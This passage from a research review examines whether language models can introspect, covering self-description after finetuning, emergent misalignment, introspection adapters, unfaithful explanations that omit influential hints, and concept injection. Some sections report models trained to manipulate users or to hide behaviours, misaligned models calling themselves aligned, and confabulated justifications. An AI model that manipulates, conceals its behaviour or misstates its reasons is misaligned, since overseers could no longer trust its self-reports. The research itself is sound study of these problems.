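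Lindsey counts this as evidence of privileged access. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a mechanism for such self-descriptions in Gemma 3 12B. The finetuning mostly added the same vector to the model's hidden states on every prompt, and when they trained such a vector directly, the model gave the same self-descriptions. The words closest to the vector for safe behaviour included "cautious" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages.

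*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended this to models trained to write insecure code or to manipulate users into saying a secret word. One vector again reproduced nearly all the self-descriptions. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code had almost nothing in common, so they are unlikely to represent a general ability to observe oneself.

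A vector that represents risk could change both a model's choices and its description of itself, even if the model never examines its choices. The vector might also make the model describe everyone else as risk-seeking, and asking the same question about a generic subject would reveal this. An observer who had seen a few of the model's choices could also describe the tendency equally well.

These results are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar. Betley and colleagues trained a model to have one strong tendency and asked the model about it, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how existing behaviour varies between situations.

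### When harmful models say they are harmful

Self-descriptions would be especially useful if they warned of harmful behaviour. Finetuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave harmfully in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes GPT-4.1 models that were finetuned to become misaligned and then trained on good examples to reverse it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first stage and fell to 0.19 after the second. Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

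Much of that correlation comes from differences between the three training stages, so an observer who knew only the stage could have predicted much of it. The repaired models' self-ratings could also be too favourable. Those first trained on wrong trivia answers rated themselves 0.14 on average after the repair, but still scored 0.43 for harmfulness.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that whether a misaligned model describes itself as misaligned depends on its training data. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice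 or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when asked each question ten times, these three models gave at least one harmful reply to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model does not need access to its internal states even to produce the correct self-descriptions. A model that has learned to play a malicious assistant may call itself malicious because such a character would.

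### Adapters that make models report their training

Some researchers train models to report what finetuning has taught them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. Without an adapter, models from the Qwen3 family named their implanted behaviours less than 10% of the time. With an adapter, the 14-billion-parameter version named 77% of new behaviours of similar kinds.

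On 56 models trained to hide a behaviour, an AI investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to unintended changes in safety, using 213 publicly available finetuned models. Its adapters also worked on models and safety categories they had not been trained on.

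False reports remain a serious problem. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to models without the behaviours it had learned to report, the models often reported those behaviours anyway. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in the sense used by Binder and colleagues.

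## Does a model explain its own decisions better than another model could?

A user can know how a model generally behaves without knowing why it gave a particular answer. The user can ask the model, but its explanation may be no more reliable than the ones Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave.

### Hints that models leave out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts to nudge models towards a particular answer. The models often followed the cue, but their written explanations gave other reasons for the answer. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with many kinds of hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If a model consistently answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint must have influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation would mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models, which write out their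 thinking before they answer, also left out hints that had influenced their answers.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. It mentioned the hint in both places in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. These figures come from a keyword search, so they show whether a model mentioned the hint, not whether it acknowledged that the hint changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that every model family it tested disclosed hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

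An omission shows that an explanation is incomplete, but it is weak evidence about self-advantage because nobody asked an outside observer the same question. The model may also have had the information and not volunteered it, as in the 55.4% of cases above. And a model that does mention the hint may only have noticed it in the prompt and guessed that it mattered, as any reader could.

These experiments also count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that always attributed its answer to the hint would get a perfect score. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using equal numbers of answers that the hint had and had not changed. They gave models their own answers and asked whether removing the hint would change them. Qwen3-8B answered yes at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had made a difference.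 The much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the same transcripts, was right about Qwen3-8B's answers around 80% of the time, compared with 50% for Qwen3-8B itself, so Qwen3-8B's self-advantage was about −30 points.

Newer models make such mistakes too. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer to a simple arithmetic problem from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the statement would not change their answers.

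### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

An explanation can be useful even if it omits something. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer. It then has to guess what the first model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the predictor's accuracy, the explanation's score is

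$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG (normalized simulatability gain) is 1 if the explanation makes the predictions perfect, 0 if it doesn't help and negative if it makes them worse. For example, GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to about 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The scores, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11% to 37%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored only 78%.

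Other failures look more like confabulation. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Between 6% and 15% of the explanations they examined misled all five predictors.

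The positive scores do not yet show that the explanations contain information about the model that wrote them. Without an explanation, predictors too often expected the model to change its answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B as the predictor wrongly expected a change 38.8% of the time. After it read the explanation, this fell to 20.4%. Any sensible explanation of the first answer might have had this effect.

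Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
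| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Every family's own explanations were better, but the replacements provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The difference in the predictors' accuracy is only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. That difference is measured against the average replacement, and the best other model would have come closer.

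Hidden reasoning may explain some of the advantage, but not all of it. A model writes this reasoning before it answers, and the other models never saw it. However, the Gemma 3 models don't write hidden reasoning, and they still had a small advantage. With reasoning switched off, the advantage was 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.9 for GPT-5.2, compared with 6.4 and 5.7 at the highest reasoning setting. Part of the advantage may still come from visible text, because Mayne and colleagues had models give their explanation before their answer in some tests, and an explanation written first can shape the answer as other reasoning does.

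A more serious limitation is that the other models were asked to explain their own answers, not the target's. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers described a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors were right about the target's answer when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

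This is evidence that a model's stated reasons fit its own decisions better than other models' reasons do. Mayne and colleagues also conclude that the explanations contain information an observer could not derive from the model's inputs and outputs, but their experiment can't show this because the other models had not studied the target's behaviour. If Claude had read a hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees, it might have noticed the emphasis on time at the company.

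### Training models to explain what happens inside them

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave the other models this kind of preparation. In the study, which first appeared in November 2025, they finetuned several models to explain the same target and compared the results. The correct explanations came from experiments on the target, so they did not depend on what it said about itself. There were three tasks:

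- **Feature descriptions.** A feature is a direction in a model's hidden states that becomes active on a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. The explainer receives the feature as a vector, inserted into its input as if it were a word, and has to describe the text that activates it.
- **Activation patching.** While the target processes "Paris is the capital of", the experimenters replace some of its hidden states with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's next word will change, and to what.
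- **Input ablation.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer has to predict whether the answer will change without the hint, and to what.

The target in the first task was Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives a judge's rating of how well the descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions. It also gives scores from a harder test with the target's complete hidden states, which measured how well each description predicted where the vector would be active. Both scores are out of 100.

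| Explainer | New features | Complete hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues count this as privileged access because the target and its close relatives did better than Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same series, did just as well as the target, so the target has no self-advantage by Song, Mahowald and Hu's near-copy test.

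All the explainers received the target's hidden states, so none was an outside observer in the usual sense either. They differed in how easily they could read those states. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B needed an extra layer to translate the vectors into their own format. On complete hidden states, the 70B model scored only 12.6 when this layer started from random numbers, and 33.8 when the researchers had first trained it to match the two models' hidden states.

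Translation probably also explains much of the target's advantage in learning speed, since Qwen3-8B had to learn to read another model's hidden states as well as describe them. After training on 0.8% of the features, Llama-3.1-8B had reached 71–89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B had reached 24–66%. Learning from fewer examples is useful in any case, because reference descriptions take substantial resources to produce.

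The other two tasks provide better evidence of a self-advantage. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the trained Qwen3-8B gave a completely correct prediction for 64.0% of the patching experiments, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the hint task, Qwen3-8B scored 83.4% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on hints. It predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but the answer actually changed in about half.

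The 25-point advantage on hints is large, and Llama didn't need to translate hidden states in this task. But a simple explanation is that Qwen can use the self-simulation Binder and colleagues proposed and answer the question as if the hint weren't there, whereas Llama can simulate only its own answer. Li and colleagues did not test a near-copy of Qwen on this task, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage would remain against one.

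### Explaining behaviour in real conversations

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported a study of a much wider range of behaviour. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for surprising responses and tested what had caused them by editing the prompts.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently caused it.

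Each such experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. They then trained models to judge claims about their own responses. The training carried over to hints, which it had not covered. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 50% to about 87% on hints in which the user stated an opinion, above Opus 4.8's 78%. On hints in multiple-choice questions, it reached only 65%, below Opus's 83%.

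To test for privileged access, the researchers trained one version of Qwen3-8B and one of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about Qwen, and another version of each on claims about Llama, using 23,944 examples per version. They then tested the models on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model did better on claims about itself than the other model did. With this many claims, the test could have missed an advantage of a point or two, but not one as large as the 25 points on hints.

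### Why the two studies disagree

The models were nearly the same in both studies, so they probably don't explain the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure of the cause but suggest two possibilities. Privileged access may be fragile. Binder and colleagues, for example, found none when they tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on hints. Alternatively, a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can use any private information. It can learn this quickly for one kind of hint, but 24,000 examples may be too few for the varied behaviour in real conversations.

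Self-simulation can also help more in some tasks than in others. In Li and colleagues' hint task, the target's answer is a single token, which the network can compute in one step. But a network is unlikely to simulate many long responses to a real prompt before it writes a word.

The outside observer also had more information in the later study. In the earlier one, Llama received the question and the hint, whereas Karvonen and colleagues also gave the observer the target's response. In the misread code example, anyone who sees the wrong range next to the names "max" and "min" has a good chance of guessing the cause.

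Finally, Karvonen and colleagues removed claims about unstable behaviour from their test set. For example, a story's heroine might change from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. Removing these claims was reasonable because such changes may be unpredictable for everyone. But a model that can simulate itself should also have its greatest advantage in predicting arbitrary choices of this kind. The researchers report that their main conclusions also hold without the filters.

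Private information may also be scarce in these cases. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools for reading Gemma's hidden states and asked it to judge claims about Gemma. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools usually detected the relevant detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal connection between them. This could be a weakness of the tools. The model might have better means of reading its own states, but the training experiment produced no evidence of that.

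*Introspective Coupling* (2026) supports the idea that self-simulation produces the advantage on hints. It trained a model to explain its original behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, and the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than the original behaviour it was trained to explain. A second model, trained to explain the first model's behaviour, did so less accurately than the first model did. The second model's explanations also fitted its own behaviour best. Binder and colleagues had found the same pattern when they trained models to predict each other's answers.

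The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Simulating an answer doesn't show why a model would give it. To test whether models can accurately report their reasons, some researchers ask them how much weight they give to different considerations, as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes.

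Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software that differed in four attributes, such as safety and durability. They estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute from its choices. The estimates predicted 80% of new choices, but models named the attribute with the most estimated influence as the most important only 61% of the time. In new conversations, the models rated how decisive each attribute was without making a choice, and their top-rated attribute matched the estimates just as often. Making the choice therefore gave the models no visible advantage in explaining it.

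A model can name the right attribute by common sense, since most people would want a drug to be safe. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by assigning the weights at random. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

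Both models learned to choose accordingly. The weights estimated from their new choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the assigned ones. In separate conversations, where the models could not see any of their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the estimated weights. For the original models, which had not had this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

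The models' reports became more accurate with practice. After the researchers trained them to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for characters that the finetuning had never covered, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

These correlations approach the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, but they do not show a self-advantage. The original models control for common sense, but they are poor outside observers because they had no information about the choices. An observer who looked up the assigned weights would have scored 0.84 and 0.87, higher than the models scored even with practice. For the new characters, the weights came from the models' existing beliefs about such characters, and another model might have the same beliefs.

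Plunkett and colleagues did not claim to have shown introspection. Finetuning might have taught the models to choose as Macbeth would and, separately, to describe Macbeth's tastes. The description would then be true, but the process behind the choices would play no part in producing it. Dillon Plunkett and coauthor Adam Morris later named this problem in the post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They compare it to a person who has read that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. She may correctly say that she is doing this herself, without having noticed herself doing it.

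A stored description can be right about the situations that training covered and wrong about new ones, while a report that depends on the decision process should change when the process does.

### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (October 2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside a network to see whether its choices and its reports have a common source. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, and trained them on choices but not on reports.

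The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose according to its assigned weights before it could accurately describe its choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The delay suggests that the ability to report did not simply come with learning to choose.

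Atkinson and colleagues then removed the effects of the training from one layer after another. The later version of the model stored the preferences five to six layers earlier than the version that reported badly. The researchers suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can only use what earlier layers have supplied. An experiment with the smaller Qwen3-14B fits this idea. Its reports were poor when training could change all 40 layers, but much better when it could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

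For the main test, they taught new characters to both versions of Qwen3-32B, using a small set of extra weights for each character. This gave them 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. They estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, then calculated the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference from 0.16 to 0.36). The extra weights contributed most to reports at layer 38 in both groups. They contributed most to choices at layer 38 in the accurate models and at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

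The estimates are approximate, so the researchers also intervened directly by switching on only the weights that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights to recover the same amount.

This is evidence against the model having learned to choose and to describe its choices entirely separately, but it is compatible with the model using a single stored fact for both. A person who has memorised the rule "always take the quietest hotel" can use it both to choose a hotel and to explain the choice. Her explanation would be causally connected to her choice, as Atkinson and colleagues require, but it would not involve monitoring the decision.

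The comparison is also confounded, because all the accurate models were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. Any other difference between the two versions could have affected the similarity scores. The two groups' scores also overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say the method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. They suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be confabulating correctly.

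A shared cause would not guarantee a self-advantage either. Another model trained on the same choices would probably learn the same preferences and might report them just as accurately, even though its report would have no causal connection to Qwen's decisions.

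## Can a model detect states measured or planted inside it?

To check a model's account of its choices, researchers first have to estimate what drove those choices. They don't have to estimate hidden states, because software can read these exactly and change them at will. Some researchers measure a hidden state and ask the model to predict the measurement. Others plant a state and ask whether the model detects anything.

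### Labels computed from hidden states

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live readout of their brain activity and learn to regulate it. Their models read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or that one hates her. The researchers recorded the hidden states $h$ for each sentence and reduced them to a single score,

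$$s = w \cdot h$$

where $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states. In one version, $w$ came from a probe that separated acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. In another, it was a principal component, one of the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Sentences with high scores got one label and those with low scores got the other. In a new conversation, the model saw a list of sentences with their labels and had to label another sentence. The models did much better than chance, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that they can monitor their own hidden states.

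But hidden states depend on the sentence, so someone who has never seen them may still be able to predict the label. If all the kind actions have the same label, the model can predict it from the sentence alone. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The new probe still gave every sentence a score, which a model with access to its hidden states could in principle report. Yet the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

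For the principal components, a classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. It was trained on the vectors that represent the words before the first layer processes them, so it had access to the input but none of the model's computation.

Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a belief. They gave the model prompts that contradicted a fact it knew, such as the claim that the capital of France is Rome. To estimate how strongly the hidden states encoded "Paris" and "Rome", they inserted those states into a separate prompt that asked the model to talk about them, and counted how often the model mentioned each city. They sorted the results into three levels, and the model had to predict the level after seeing 30 labelled examples.

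Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted the levels with 42% to 54% accuracy. Singh and colleagues' classifiers reached 48% to 57%, even though they saw only the unprocessed vectors for two names, such as France and Rome, and nothing that indicated the prompt contained a falsehood. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably.

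Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. The same change would occur if the model were predicting the level from the names, because the injection changes how the model represents those names.

These controls show that a model can do both tasks without privileged self-access, but not that the models did them that way. The classifiers for the belief task also learned from 450 examples, many more than the models saw. Shuffling the moral labels makes the other task very hard, because the direction the shuffled labels define may play no role in the model's computation. Similarly, a person can tell that she is hungry but not how active an arbitrary set of her neurons is. It is therefore hard to choose a direction that tests self-access fairly, because a model can infer its activation along a meaningful direction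 from the text and may have no way of reading its activation along a meaningless one.

Aoki and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the visible text fixed. The models repeated the same sentence for 50 turns and tried to raise a score computed from their hidden states, without being told what it measured. Across four models and three datasets, the effects were small and inconsistent.

### Planting a concept

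Planting a state also lets the experimenter keep the text the same. In the concept injection experiments of Lindsey, the software first records a model's hidden states just before it replies to a request such as "Tell me about bread." Subtracting the average for many other words leaves a vector $v$ that stands for bread. The experimenter then tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its mind and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On injection trials, the software adds the vector to the hidden states at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply:

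$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v$$

Here $t$ is the position in the text and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection.

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness sets four criteria for a model's report on its own internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. This dependence must be internal rather than pass through text the model has already written. The report must also come from a representation of the state, rather than translate the state directly into words.

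The last criterion explains why the model has to say whether it detects anything. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" because this is a natural reply, and then write "love" because of the stimulation, without having noticed anything. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) supplied the start of the reply, in which the model says yes and introduces the word. The injected concept was then the most likely next word for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in another. The concept clearly reached the output, but the models didn't have to detect it for this to happen.

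In Lindsey's experiments, a trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to have detected an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one, though a false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce this result.

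Most trials failed. Weak injections usually went undetected, and strong ones could take over the reply. For example, after an injection of "dust", the model reported a faint speck of dust. In another trial, with "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting any thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Explaining the experiment to the model also helped considerably. When Lindsey just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

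An outside observer who sees only the prompt cannot tell whether there was an injection, because the text is always the same. If half of the trials have one, the observer will be right 50% of the time. A model that detects 20% of injections and has no false alarms will be right 60% of the time, so its self-advantage is 10 percentage points.

Lindsey also tested whether models use such information without being asked to introspect. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in Opus 4.1's response and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread earlier in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It seems to have compared the word with its earlier hidden states, which an outside reader could not do.

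Opus 4 and 4.1 are now well behind the best models. Outside researchers can't inject vectors into closed models, so most later experiments use open ones. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, November 2026) tested six open models that accept both images and text. When shown a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B detected 44.7% of injected concepts and named 34.7% without claiming to see them. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. If half the trials had injections, it would be right about 72% of the time, a self-advantage of 22 points. None of the other five models, including the newer Qwen3.5-35B, could reliably identify injected concepts.

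### A tendency to say yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to questions in general. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers.

Smaller models can fail this control because injection pushes them towards "yes" even on unrelated questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far this shifted the logits from "no" towards "yes". After correction for the model's usual preference for "no", it seemed to detect up to 97.3% of injections. But the strongest injections shifted the answer by 3.19 logits when the question was about an injected thought and by 3.22 when it was about facts, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength,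 the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same bias towards "yes" in small open models.

Factual questions may be too easy a control, because a model that is certain of an answer needs a large push to change it. *Latent Introspection* therefore also included confusing questions. Injections changed the probability of a yes to the factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. In several conditions, they changed it more for the confusing questions than for questions about injections, but the largest change, 39.1 points, was for a question about injections.

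Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions that resembled the real one. With an injection at one layer and strength, Qwen3-235B answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They also asked whether another model had received an injection, a question similar to Blandfort and Pawar's generic-subject question. At many layers, Qwen answered yes to this as often as it did about itself. At some layers, it answered yes clearly more often about itself than to any control question, so a bias towards yes cannot explain all the detections there.

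Asking where the injection is avoids the bias. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do both only when the concept was injected in the early layers.

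In that task, the model was told that one sentence contained an injection. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added "none" as an answer in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They marked ten words in a prompt, either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing, and scored only the first token of the reply.

| Model | Correct position, with an injection | Correct "none", without an injection |
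|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Injecting random vectors of the same size brought accuracy below 10%, so the size of the change does not explain the result. But Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier test. Accuracy also depended on how they labelled the words. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection.

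To locate an injection, a model may need to do little more than attend to whatever stands out, much as a word in bold type might attract attention. Zou and colleagues found one or two attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier text) that attend to the token just after the injected one. When the researchers redirected these heads to another position, the models most often gave that position as the answer. Asking which of the ten words is the most interesting would show whether an injection also makes a model more likely to pick the injected word when the question has nothing to do with injections.

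### Injections or anything unusual

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has changed my hidden states" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they made the prompt odd but left the hidden states unchanged. In one example, they told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and had to relate everything to it.

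When the only possible answers were an injection or nothing, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 10.9% of real injections and 48.5% of prompt manipulations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also often mistook prompt manipulations for injections. Singh and colleagues then offered prompt manipulation as a third answer. Llama-3.1-70B responded as follows in one of the two versions of this test:

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
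|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injection | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. But Llama's answers contain some information about the cause, since it reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a prompt manipulation. The rates varied a lot between concepts, and Llama was close to chance in the other version of the test.

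A model's failure on this test is hard to interpret. The strange instructions were visible to the model, so it could have identified the prompt manipulation just by reading. A model that missed it may have misunderstood the task, which would be little evidence about its access to its hidden states. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success with two possible answers does not show sensitivity to injections in particular, not that the models cannot introspect.

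Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that Claude models can keep planted content apart from what they read. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept when asked what they were thinking about, and could still copy out the sentence when asked to.

Gemma-3-27B does not make this separation reliably. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it both what it saw and what thought it detected. At the usual injection strength, it claimed to see the injected concept in the empty grey image on 22.7% of trials, and at twice that strength on 51%. When the image showed an unrelated object, it correctly reported the injected thought only 2.7% of the time, down from 34.7%. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, usually naming something associated with the object, such as temptation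 for an apple. Its very low false-alarm rate therefore applies only to some prompts.

A model can detect a planted thought only if it has something to compare it with. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes open models injected with a false belief about the request they were working on. The models did not notice the false belief and invented reasons to defend it. The paper suggests that they had nothing left to compare it with, because the injection had changed the belief they would have used as a baseline.

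### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. Partial recognition of the concept should have produced wrong guesses related to it.

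Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming it. In one, Lederman and Mahowald began the conversation by having the model reply with the concept, such as "Bread", instead of "Ok". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection when the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the middle and late layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. In the third, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

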